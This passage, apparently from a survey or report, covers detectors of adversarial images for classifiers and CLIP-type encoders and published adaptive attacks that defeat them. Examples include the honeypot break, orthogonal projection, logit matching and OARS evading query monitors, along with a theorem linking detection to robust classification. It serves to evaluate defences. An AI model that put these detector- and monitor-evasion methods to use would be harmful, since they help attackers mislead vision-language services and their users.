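- It can read a third model that is neither, as A4D does when it uses CLIP to protect a classifier.

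The signal should be strongest in the surrogate, because the attacker optimized the perturbation to change that model's output. The victim's output must also change if the attack succeeds, but the change may be smaller or less unusual. A third model may hardly react, because the attacker didn't optimize against it and the attack can succeed without changing its output. By the formula above, a detector that reads a model with 55% agreement would measure a tenth of the effect. A larger budget can make up for this, and would help more if the detector responds to pixel noise as well as to features.

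A company with a secret model could run a detector on public CLIP encoders, because attackers are likely to use those encoders as surrogates. The detector would then examine embeddings from the model that the perturbation affects most. This should help more against X-Transfer, which pushes embeddings away from their clean values, than against M-Attack, which pulls them toward the embedding of another ordinary image, a case that GeoDetect's theory doesn't cover.

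The main tests of GeoDetect, Test-Time Padding, A4D and the response profile used other attacks, so the results don't show how well these methods would detect M-Attack images. The closest evidence is MirrorCheck's tests on the transferred version of AttackVLM, which, like M-Attack, uses surrogate models to match a target. MirrorCheck detected those images well with BLIP-2 but poorly with MiniGPT-4.

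M-Attack could be harder for MirrorCheck to detect. MirrorCheck uses separate encoders to compare the input image with one generated from its caption. If these encoders resemble the attacker's surrogates, they may also embed the attacked image close to the target. The caption would describe the target and the generated image would show it, so the two images would have similar embeddings and MirrorCheck would miss the attack.

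When an attack made on one model fails to transfer to another, the second model can give a vague description of the image. Li, Zhao and colleagues looked at images from three earlier attacks that hadn't produced the intended description. GPT-4o called 6% to 21% of them "blurry", "abstract" or something similarly vague, and Gemini 2.0 did so for 45% to 76%. A company could log such answers, but the log would also include users' genuinely blurry photographs and would miss successful attacks, which produce confident descriptions.

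### USAD: testing a batch of images

A weak signal is easier to detect in many images together than in one. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a batch of incoming images as a whole. It compares the batch with a reference set of clean images, using features from a classifier's second-to-last layer.

Their first statistic compares how widely the features spread. It uses a Gaussian kernel ℓ, which equals 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart:

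V(X) = 1 − average of ℓ(x, x′) over pairs of different images in X

VD = ( V(X) − V(Y) )²

If the average similarity is 0.60 in the clean set and 0.45 in the batch, V is 0.40 and 0.55 respectively, and the variance discrepancy (VD) is 0.0225.

The second statistic, PCD, compares how the features of individual images react to noise. Zhou and colleagues add random noise to each image 200 times, with a standard deviation of one brightness level. They compute the covariance matrix of the resulting features, and measure how different these matrices are in X and Y. USAD then combines the two statistics:

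T = tᵀ S⁻¹ t, where t = (VD, PCD)

S is the covariance of the two statistics over pairs of clean batches, so a statistic that varies widely without any attack gets less weight.

To decide whether T is unusually large, USAD mixes the images from X and Y, splits them at random into two new groups of the original sizes, and computes T again. It repeats this 100 times and flags the batch if at most four of the splits give a T as large as the real one. When the batch and the reference set come from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is, this limits false alarms to 5% of batches.

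In the transfer test, the detector always used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, while the attacks were made on that network or one of three others. Each batch contained 50 images, all attacked with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the share of batches flagged by USAD and by SAMMD, an earlier batch test that mainly compares the groups' average features.

| Model used to compute the attack | SAMMD, AutoAttack | SAMMD, PGD | SAMMD, FGSM | USAD, all five attacks |
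|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 56.2% | 61.0% | 100% |
| WideResNet-28 | 38.7% | 31.9% | 76.9% | 100% |
| WideResNet-70 | 39.8% | 19.9% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Swin Transformer | 36.5% | 40.3% | 60.0% | 100% |

SAMMD's results support the idea that an attack leaves a weaker signal in a model it wasn't computed on, although FGSM is an exception. The size of the drop is uncertain because, in another of the paper's tests with the same budget and batch size, SAMMD flagged 83.2% of ResNet-18's PGD batches. USAD's results show that the signal can still be detected in another model if the detector measures a suitable property. PCD alone also flagged every batch, so the way features react to noise changed even in a network the attacker had not used.

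It is less clear whether USAD detected successful attacks. Zhou and colleagues say they test images that fool the threatened classifier, but in the transfer test that classifier could be either ResNet-18 or the model used to compute the attack. USAD might also have reacted to the size of the perturbation. A comparison with clean images carrying random noise of the same size would help settle this.

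### What USAD misses

Most images sent to a service are normally clean, which makes detection much harder. The next table shows how often USAD flagged batches in which some images were attacked with PGD, computed on ResNet-18 itself with a budget of 8/255.

| Share of images attacked | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
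| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | – | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Because USAD flags about 5% of clean batches, it was almost useless when only 1% or 2% of the images in a batch were attacks. Zhou and colleagues show that when the share of attacked images halves, detecting them takes about four times as much data. With n reference images and m images in the batch, the effective amount of data is nm/(n + m). The tests used 100 reference images, so increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 raised this figure only from 33 to 91. More reference images would help, but USAD would still miss an attacker who sends a single image among thousands.

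Testing each account's uploads separately could raise the share of attacked images in a batch. Someone who adds X-Transfer's perturbation to every upload would then fill whole batches with attacked images, which is when USAD works best. Zhou and colleagues also show how to rank the images in a flagged batch by their contribution to the score, but their guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover individual images.

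The guarantee also depends on the reference set. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of clean photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. VD raised false alarms on 9.8% of batches from it, and PCD on 7.8%. After Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds to reduce both rates to 1%, each statistic still detected over 99% of fully attacked PGD batches. An operator would need clean images typical of those its own users submit to make the same correction.

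When the attacker also tried to keep USAD's score low, USAD still flagged 81.8% of attacked batches of 10 images and 99.8% of batches of 20. VD alone flagged only 18.6% of the batches of 10, so PCD accounted for most of the detection. The attack gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and lowering the score, and the paper's iterative attacks ran for only five steps, so a better-optimized attack could evade USAD more often. All of these results come from image classifiers, not from CLIP or similar encoders.

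### GraphRectify: moving a detector to a new model

A company that replaces its encoder has a different transfer problem, because a detector trained on the old model's features may not work on the new one's. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) studies how to move the detector to the new model. The attacks in its tests target the new classifier directly, so the results don't show how well the detector handles perturbations computed on a surrogate model.

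Their detector takes features from four stages of a classifier and converts each set into a vector of 128 numbers. A small network then looks at the four vectors and how similar they are to one another, and produces a score. When the classifier changes, this network stays the same, but each vector v from the new classifier receives a correction:

v′ = v + 0.1 · tanh( R(v, u) )

Here u is the old classifier's corresponding vector for the same image, and R is a small network trained on clean and attacked images. The tanh function keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so no number in v can change by more than 0.1. The method must run both the old and new classifiers on every image.

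Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three changes of classifier, using small convolutional networks and 32×32-pixel images. The attacker knew the detector and tried to fool it and the classifier at the same time, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives AUROC averaged over three datasets, four attacks and five amounts of training data from the new setting.

| Detector on the new classifier | AUROC |
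|---|---|
| Old detector without adaptation | 29.9% |
| New detector trained from scratch | 84.0% |
| GraphRectify | 87.7% |

GraphRectify did better on average than a new detector with 5% or more of the training data, but worse with 1% (76.4% compared with 78.9%). Its lead was largest when the new classifier was a MobileNetV2, which has a different design from the old one (85.0% compared with 78.1%).

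Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute the unadapted detector's AUROC of 29.9% to the mismatch between the two classifiers' features. The attack itself could also explain it, because an attacker who can easily lower the detector's score will push the scores of attacked images below those of clean ones.

The AUROC of 87.7% is probably too high an estimate for a determined attacker. GraphRectify's AUROC was 83.6% against a single-step attack and 91.2% against a 100-step attack, even though more steps should make the detector easier to evade. This may be because the attack's objective adds the classifier's loss to a detection penalty with equal weights, and the classifier's loss can keep growing long after the label is wrong. The extra steps may therefore make the classifier more confident in its mistake instead of helping the attack evade the detector.

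### Watching for repeated queries

Query attacks such as Square submit many slightly altered copies of one photograph. Ordinary users rarely send hundreds of nearly identical pictures, so a service can look across submissions for this pattern, which can't be seen in any single image.

Stateful Detection, a method from Chen, Carlini and Wagner, stores a compact description of each user's recent images. It computes a k-NN score for every new image against the earlier ones and flags the account if the score is too low, because a close resemblance to earlier images is suspicious. Blacklight, a later system, rounds the pixel values, computes short codes from overlapping segments of the rounded values, and checks how many codes a new image shares with earlier ones. It compares images from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker.

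OARS, an attack on such systems, uses their rejections as information. The attacker first sends test images to find out how different two queries must be for the service to accept both. They then adjust an ordinary query attack so that its queries stay at least that far apart, and try a different change whenever the service rejects a query. Query attacks that Blacklight had blocked could succeed again with this adjustment. A service could make OARS harder by giving unhelpful answers to suspicious queries instead of rejecting them, but legitimate users flagged by mistake would get those answers too.

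Transfer attacks avoid this kind of monitoring. The attacker does all the trial and error on their own computer and uploads only the finished image, which is why Huang and colleagues call such attacks stealthier than query attacks. An attacker who needs several attempts can use a different photograph each time. X-Transfer makes this especially easy because the same perturbation works on unrelated photographs, which leaves a monitor no basis for linking the uploads.

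## Attacks designed to fool the model and the detector together

An attacker who knows about a detector must make the model give a wrong answer while keeping the detector's score below its threshold. Independent researchers have attacked published detectors this way since 2017 and have defeated nearly every one they chose. In many cases, the developers had already run such a test and concluded that their detector was robust. The result of such a test therefore depends heavily on the quality of the attack.

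### The joint objective

The usual method subtracts the detector's score from the loss that PGD maximizes:

maximize L(x + δ) − λ · s(x + δ), where no value in δ exceeds ε in size

L is the model's loss, s is the detector's score, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector. The weighted objective only approximates what the attacker needs, which is an L high enough to fool the model and an s low enough to evade the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues call the resulting problem "perturbation waste" in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). The attack can use up its perturbation budget lowering a score that is already low enough while the model still gives the right answer, or raising a loss that is already high enough while the detector still flags the input.

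An invented image with two pixels shows how this happens. The attacker changes the pixels by a and b, each between −1 and 1. Suppose that

L = 2a + b, and the model errs if L exceeds 1.3

s = 2a − b, and the detector flags the image if s exceeds 0

Raising b helps with both goals. Raising a helps to fool the model but also raises the detector's score. The joint objective is

L − λs = (2 − 2λ) · a + (1 + λ) · b

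so the attack pushes b up to 1, and pushes a as far as it can go in a direction that depends on λ.

| Weight λ | Final a and b | L | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 | 1 | The model errs, but the detector flags the image |
| Exactly 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | −1 | The model is right |
| Above 1 | −1 and 1 | −1 | −3 | The model is right |

Many solutions exist, such as a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, which give L = 1.5 and s = −0.3, but no weight finds them. Real models are not linear, so some weight may succeed, but the attacker doesn't know which one in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues add that a weight that suits the end of the search may not suit the beginning. A detector can therefore look robust only because the tester chose a poor weight.

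### When the detector has no usable gradient

PGD needs the gradient of s, and some detectors contain steps that don't provide a useful one. For example, the rounding in feature squeezing gives the same output for most tiny changes to a pixel, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, run the real rounding step to compute the score, but compute the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. This works because a rounded image is close to the original, though the gradient is slightly wrong and the attack may need more iterations. For a step that changes the image more, the attacker can look for a smooth function with similar outputs to use in its place, as MirrorCheck's developers did when they replaced the caption with a small network.

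Random steps cause a different problem, because the gradient changes with every run. The attacker can average it over many runs.

It is also possible to avoid the detector's score altogether. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr and colleagues, recommends choosing a clean image x* from another class and minimizing

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x*)‖²

where φ gives the features that the detector reads. If the two sets of features match closely, any score computed from φ alone will be about as normal for the attacked image as for x*. The attacker needs to know which features the detector reads, but not how it turns them into a score.

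### Ten early detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attack searches for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label, so it has no fixed perturbation budget. They measured how much the perturbation's ℓ2 size had to increase to fool the detector as well as the classifier. The table covers the five detectors for which they reported this increase.

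| Detector | Dataset | Detection rate when the attack ignores it | Perturbation size without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Metzen's network | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.17 → 0.23 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | Effective | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
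| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About 5 times larger, at 1.1 |

The adaptive attacks evaded all of them, with a success rate of 100% against the first two methods and 98% against dropout. On MNIST, the perturbations that evaded kernel density and dropout were large enough to begin to be noticeable. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations remained imperceptible even for dropout, the only method that Carlini and Wagner thought their attacks had not completely broken.

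The dropout detector still caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed to fool it and the model together. If the evaluation had stopped there, dropout would have looked much stronger. The attack had to make the model mislabel the image while keeping the uncertainty score low, but no single weight balanced these two goals because the score depends on the model's probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude. The next attack fixed several random dropout patterns and searched for an image that every resulting network would mislabel in the same way. Such an image automatically has low uncertainty because the networks agree.

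Most of the other methods had problems even before the attacker adapted. One detector looked for unusual values in an image's last principal components, the directions in which clean images vary least. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of the digit images are almost always black and an attack makes them slightly brighter. It found no difference on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade it by leaving those components unchanged. A detector that applied principal component analysis to hidden layers caught 62% of attacks on MNIST, with a false-positive rate of 37%. A batch test failed to distinguish 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. Kernel density also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of attacked images had a higher density than their originals.

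The remaining two methods changed the input instead of computing a score. Blurring the image removed 80% of the weakest attacks. But a blur is equivalent to an extra layer at the front of the network, so an attack can account for it, and when Carlini and Wagner's attack did, the perturbations didn't need to be any larger. Reducing an image to its principal components left the classifier easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network with no defense.

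*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested whether combining several weak detectors produces a strong one, and found that the combinations were not much harder to defeat than their parts. Its attacks used small perturbations to defeat feature squeezing, with single squeezers and with the combined detector, as well as a combination of other detectors.

### MagNet without access to its parameters

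MagNet's developers did not claim that it would resist an attacker with full knowledge. They assumed that the attacker would know the classifier and the type of defense, but not the weights of its autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, accepted this assumption and trained 32 autoencoders of their own. They then minimized the sum of three terms:

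‖δ‖² + c · (classification loss) + d · (detection loss)

The attack sums the classification loss over the attacker's 32 repair networks and the detection loss over the attacker's 32 detectors. It sets the weights c and d by search. Carlini and Wagner set the thresholds of their copies to flag 1% of clean images, ten times the share that the real MagNet flags, so that an image that passed the copies would probably pass the original too.

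The attack produced the chosen wrong label on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. MagNet's only benefit against this attacker was to increase the size of the perturbation, by 37% on MNIST (from 1.64 to 2.25) and by 50% on CIFAR-10 (from 0.30 to 0.45).

### Local intrinsic dimensionality and the noise test

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, including the LID detector, which Ma and colleagues had not presented as a complete defense. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with LID was 5% under attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). According to a later paper on honeypots, the detector is vulnerable to attacked images that the model misclassifies with high confidence. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' earlier finding that LID's performance varied with the attack's confidence.

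The noise test of Roth and colleagues lasted longer because their own adaptive attack had missed part of the problem. Their score g measures how much noise helps another class z against the predicted class y. It is the sum of two parts:

g = (average lead of z over y with noise) + (lead of y over z without noise)

PGD makes the model very confident, so the second part becomes unusually large. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops near a class boundary, where noise easily changes the label, so the first part becomes large. Both are easy to detect, but an adversarial image with ordinary confidence and stability is harder to detect.

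In the earlier invented example for this test, "dog" led "cat" by 3 without noise and by only 0.6 with noise, so g was 2.4. If an attack keeps the lead at 3 without noise but raises it to 2.7 with noise, g falls to 0.3, which was the average for clean dog images.

Tramèr and colleagues produced such images by matching the logits of a clean image from another class. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the detector's developers, Roth and colleagues, had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% against their strongest attack. Matching the logits reduced that rate to 17%. When the detector combined ten kinds of noise, the rate was 10%, because each additional check requires looser thresholds to keep the same false-positive rate. When the attack also averaged the matching objective over the noise, the detection rate was 0% and the classifier mislabeled every image. Roth and colleagues had averaged over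 noise too, but their attack still rewarded excessive confidence. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini and colleagues, 2019) independently presented a very similar attack.

### Other detectors re-tested in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses in all, and four others included a detector.

One was a generative classifier, which reconstructs the image for each possible class and flags unusual class probabilities. Its CIFAR-10 version works on features from a separate, pretrained network, much as many products build on a public encoder. An attack that matched these features to those of an image from another class succeeded every time with a budget of 8/255. It could ignore the classifier and its detector because both received only the features. An attacker could use the same approach against any detector that reads only CLIP's embedding, though encoders may make this harder. Zini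 and colleagues easily disrupted the descriptions given by four chat models but had much less success in forcing particular descriptions, so matching a chosen embedding closely may need a larger budget than moving away from the clean one.

Another detector flagged an image if noise changed the model's answer, or if the image was too far from a class boundary. Its developers attacked it with a single objective that combined four terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an ordinary PGD image, on which the model was wrong and very confident, and gradually blended it with the clean original. One of the blended images was usually stable enough under noise and close enough to the boundary to pass both checks. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections.

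The third detector protected speech recognition. It transcribed part of a recording and flagged the recording if the result didn't match that part of the full transcript. The attack produced the attacker's chosen transcript and evaded detection every time. It needed a median change of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the detector. The detector's developers had tried nearly the same attack with much less success.

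The fourth defense was only partly defeated. It has a separate detector for each class, and each detector is trained on attacks computed against it. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the developers reported that 30% of images withstood attack in one version and 55% in another. Tramèr and colleagues reduced these figures to 11% and 37%. The original attack raised the scores of all the wrong classes at once, although satisfying the detector for one of them would have been enough. Their improved attack targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result. Adding more steps and starting points lowered the figures by only about one percentage point, so they considered their estimate close to the true robustness.

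### Honeypots

Shan, Wenger and colleagues tried to control which weakness an attacker finds. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), by Shan, Wenger and colleagues, the defender plants hidden patterns, called trapdoors or honeypots, while training a classifier. The defense works as follows:

1. The defender adds a chosen pattern, such as a set of small squares, to some training images and labels them all as one class. The classifier learns that the pattern means that class.
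2. The defender records the signature of the pattern, which is the average of the classifier's features over images that contain it.
3. The detector flags a new image if the cosine similarity between its features and the signature exceeds a threshold.

The planted pattern is an easy shortcut to the wrong class, so PGD, which follows the steepest path, tends to end up with features similar to the signature. Backdoor as Probe, the CLIP detector that adds a hidden response to one layer, is based on a related idea.

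Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the original version of this defense with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The defense's developers had reported an AUROC of at least 97% on earlier attacks. Carlini began with the standard joint objective and found that a weight of 5 was too small and 10 was too large, but 8 worked. The attack reduced AUROC to 46%. The developers had tested the same objective without success, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them.

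He then stopped using a fixed weight. Instead, the attack targeted the classifier whenever the current image was still classified correctly, and the detector whenever it was misclassified. AUROC fell to 2%, so attacked images almost always looked less suspicious than clean ones. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector caught no attacks. Breaking the detector took two and a half hours, including reading the code.

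Keeping the signature secret did not help, because ordinary attacks on the classifier produce features close to it. Carlini could therefore estimate the signature by averaging the features of his own attacked images. The trigger in Backdoor as Probe also comes from an average over attacked images, so an attacker with the same encoder could probably estimate it in a similar way.

Shan and colleagues acknowledged that such attacks weaken trapdoors, and added more randomness and layers to the defense. Carlini did not test the changed version, so he called the break partial. A year later, Bryniarski and colleagues also defeated a version that ignored a random selection of features.

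### Orthogonal projection

Alternating between the two goals avoids perturbation waste, but a step toward one goal can undo progress toward the other. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore remove the part of each step that interferes. Let g_L be the gradient of the model's loss and g_s the gradient of the detector's score. While the model is still right, the attack moves along

g_L − (g_L · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) · g_s

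This direction is orthogonal (at right angles) to g_s, so a small step barely changes the detector's score. Once the model is wrong, the attack moves along

−g_s + (g_L · g_s / ‖g_L‖²) · g_L

which lowers the detector's score and barely changes the model's loss.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the attack has reached a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. L is 1.5, so the model is wrong, but s is 0.5, so the detector flags the image. The gradients are (2, 1) for L and (2, −1) for s. A step of 0.1 along −g_s leads to (0.3, 0.6), where s is 0 but L has dropped to 1.2 and the model is right again. The projected direction is (−0.8, 1.6). A step of 0.25 along it leads to (0.3, 0.9), where L is still 1.5 and s is −0.3, so the attack succeeds.

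They tested this method, and a simpler one that alternates without projection, on four detectors that nobody had yet broken in the versions they used. Besides the honeypot, these were:

- Dense-layer analysis trains a network on the classifier's internal features, as Metzen's detector does.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier with a second one that transforms the image first, and flags disagreement.
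- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual patterns in the differences between neighboring pixels, a technique for finding hidden messages in images.

The table gives the share of attacks that produced a randomly chosen wrong label and escaped detection, using the better of the two methods. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255.

| Detector | Developers' result, budget 0.01 | Budget 0.01, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 5% false positives | Budget 0.031, 50% false positives |
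|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense-layer analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The first three tests used CIFAR-10 and the last used ImageNet. At the larger budget, most attacks evaded detection even when the detector was set to reject half of all clean images.

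Projection was not always better. Against dense-layer analysis with the smaller budget, it succeeded on only 37% of images, while the simpler method succeeded on 83%. For the steganalysis test, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's final classifier with a small neural network that has a gradient. The result shows that an attacker can control the pixel statistics, but it doesn't directly test the original detector.

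### No independent re-tests of CLIP detectors yet

Searches of research preprints found no independent re-test of GeoDetect, Test-Time Padding, A4D, the response profile, Backdoor as Probe or any other detector for CLIP-type encoders. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, Vashagh and Razavi-Far, and Wang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on their own detectors, while the papers on A4D and Test-Time Padding report no such attack. Several of these detectors date from 2026, so the lack of a published attack that defeats them is only weak evidence of their strength.

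*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* provides the closest independent evidence, describing the defeat of six recent CLIP defenses. More generally, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defense for multimodal systems satisfactorily combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability to large models.

Developers' tests of their own defenses deserve some skepticism, even when thorough. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet the team used better attacks to get past all thirteen defenses they examined, at least partly. Developers have less reason to keep looking once an attack fails, and a failed attack looks the same whether the detector is strong or the attack has a mistake.

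Some detectors do resist such attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defenses against visible patches on networks that locate objects. An adaptive attack easily bypassed the defense SAC but hardly affected another, PAD. PAD relies on properties common to patches, and removing those properties makes a patch less effective. A detector of small perturbations would have a similar advantage if it measured something that every successful attack needed. The re-tests from 2017 to 2021 found no such property for classifiers, and no one has yet shown one for encoders.

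### Randomness and secrecy as defenses

Developers often respond to these defeats by making the detector random, so that the attacker cannot know exactly what it will compute. The best evidence that randomness helps comes from dropout, which required perturbations about five times larger on CIFAR-10. But those perturbations were still imperceptible, and attackers could find them by averaging over the random choices. The noise test used far more randomness, yet it caught nothing once the attacker optimized the right objective. Random detectors can also give the attacker extra chances. The generative classifier mislabeled even clean MNIST images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

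Keeping parameters secret has worked little better. MagNet and the honeypot both failed even when the attacker didn't know them. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Metzen's detector on separate halves of MNIST and attacked one. The resulting images also evaded the other copy 84% of the time, or 98% with perturbations 28% larger. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one with full access.

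In all of these tests, the attacker knew what kind of detector was in use and had similar training data. An operator who keeps the whole method secret should be safer, but *Adversarial Example Defenses* found that attacks designed for one detector often worked on others. An attacker could also make an altered image's embedding match that of an ordinary image without knowing which score the operator computes from the embedding. A detector that uses the encoder's earlier layers or compares the image with a padded copy could still catch this attack.

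### Higher costs and limited access

A detector could still be worthwhile if it made attacks harder. Computation is a small obstacle, since Bryniarski and colleagues needed a few minutes on one graphics processor for their CIFAR-10 attacks and a few hours for ImageNet. The size of the perturbation matters more. With detectors in place, attacks needed perturbations about 10% to 85% larger on MNIST and up to five times as large on CIFAR-10. This could stop an attacker who must keep the perturbation under a strict limit, but one who only needs the image to look normal to people can usually make the perturbation larger.

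*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) makes a similar argument about attacks that send many queries. OARS, the attack that learns from a service's rejections, succeeded against the paper's query-monitoring system only by adding substantial noise, and the paper argues that any other adaptive attack would have to do the same. A test of OARS doesn't show this, because OARS was designed before the system existed.

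A stronger argument is that many real attackers lack access to the model. Tramèr and colleagues agree that transfer attacks are often weak and that the best ones typically succeed less than half the time. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats as an open question whether defenses that fail against an attacker with full access might withstand an adaptive attacker without it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still describes adaptive attacks without full access as largely unexplored, though it shows that they can defeat defenses that alter a model's output scores to mislead the attacker. So a detector that fails against an attacker with full access may still protect a secret model. This argument is much weaker for products built on a public encoder, where only the detector is secret.

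Developers can also train the detector on the attacks that evade it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does this with attacks on both the classifier and the detector, including orthogonal projection. Tramèr and colleagues only partly defeated a set of class detectors trained in a similar way, which gives the approach some independent support. But it can protect only against attacks about as strong as those used in training, or weaker. One version of those class detectors was still less robust than a classifier trained on attacked images and used without a detector.

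One could also combine a detector with a model whose features are hard to change. Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work poorly on such a classifier, but leave open how well the noise test would perform on it. The CLIP encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues retrained would be a natural choice for testing this combination.

### What a sound adaptive test must include

The defeats show several ways in which a test can fail to find an attack that exists. A convincing test should meet these conditions:

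- **The objective matches the goal.** A higher value should always mean that the attack is closer to fooling the model and passing the detector. The attack on the class detectors failed this condition because it also rewarded raising scores that didn't matter.
- **The attack covers the whole system.** It should include every change the defense makes to the image, use a stand-in for any step without a usable gradient, and average over all random choices.
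- **The tester tries several kinds of attack.** These should include different weights, alternating steps with and without projection, matching the features of clean images, and attacks that don't use gradients. They should run until more steps and more starting points no longer help.
- **The results pass basic checks.** An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and full access should beat limited access. Larger budgets should help, and an unlimited budget should always succeed. An attack that targets the detector should do at least as well as one that ignores it.
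- **The paper reports complete success rates.** An image counts as a successful attack only if it both fools the model and escapes detection. The paper should give this share at a stated false-positive rate, preferably 1% or lower, and on data more varied than MNIST.

None of the developers' own adaptive tests of GeoDetect, the response profile, Backdoor as Probe and MirrorCheck, described earlier, fully meets these conditions. GraphRectify, the detector designed to work across different classifiers, was harder to evade with 100 attack steps than with one, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign that an attack is stuck. These detectors may be stronger than the ones that failed, but their tests cannot show that they are.

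## What theory says about how hard detection is

Re-tests that defeat individual detectors can't show that the next one will fail too. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if a detector judges images one by one and withstands every attack within a budget ε, it can be used to build a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2. Researchers have measured for years how robust classifiers can be made, so they can use this result to check claims about detectors.

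### What counts as robust

The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as a single system f. Given an image, f outputs either a label or ⊥, which means that it rejects the image. Let x be a clean image with the correct label y, and let d be a distance between images, such as the ℓ∞ norm of their difference. Tramèr uses three error rates:

- The risk is the share of clean images for which f(x) ≠ y.
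- The robust risk of a classifier without a detector is the share of clean images for which some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y.
- The robust risk with detection is the share of clean images for which f(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε gets a label other than y.

Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a system can't do well by rejecting everything. Rejecting an altered image, or accepting it with the correct label, is not an error. Errors on altered images are measured in the worst case, so the system fails on an image if even one perturbation within the budget gets past the detector and changes the label, even if it would catch every other perturbation.

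### Turning a detector into a classifier

The new classifier handles an incoming image x̂ as follows:

1. It runs f on x̂. If f gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If f rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and outputs the label f gives to that image.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

Suppose f is robust on x up to distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂. The search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image x′ instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

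d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Since f is robust up to ε, it must give x′ the correct label, so the classifier is right.

For example, with ε = 8/255, an attacker raises one color value in the clean image from 100 to 104, and f rejects the resulting image. The search then tries values from 100 to 108, and likewise varies every other color value by up to 4 levels in either direction. This range includes the original 100 and extends no more than 8 levels from it, so the guarantee covers every image in the search.

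If the attacker could raise the value to 105, a search within 4 levels would span 101 to 109. It would miss the clean image and include values that the guarantee doesn't cover. Searching within 5 levels would recover the clean image but reach as far as 110. The argument therefore works only up to half the budget. Likewise, an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

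The search makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and with up to nine settings for each, there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to try. A gradient-based search might find an accepted image much sooner, but this isn't guaranteed.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. If an attacker moves x by up to ε to produce x̂, the midpoint is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so the detector accepts x̂ only if the classifier labels x̂ correctly too. But the detector also rejects every clean image on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

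### Checking published claims

Detector papers rarely report the robust risk with detection, but a false-positive rate and a detection rate are enough to limit it:

robust risk with detection ≤ false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error on clean images

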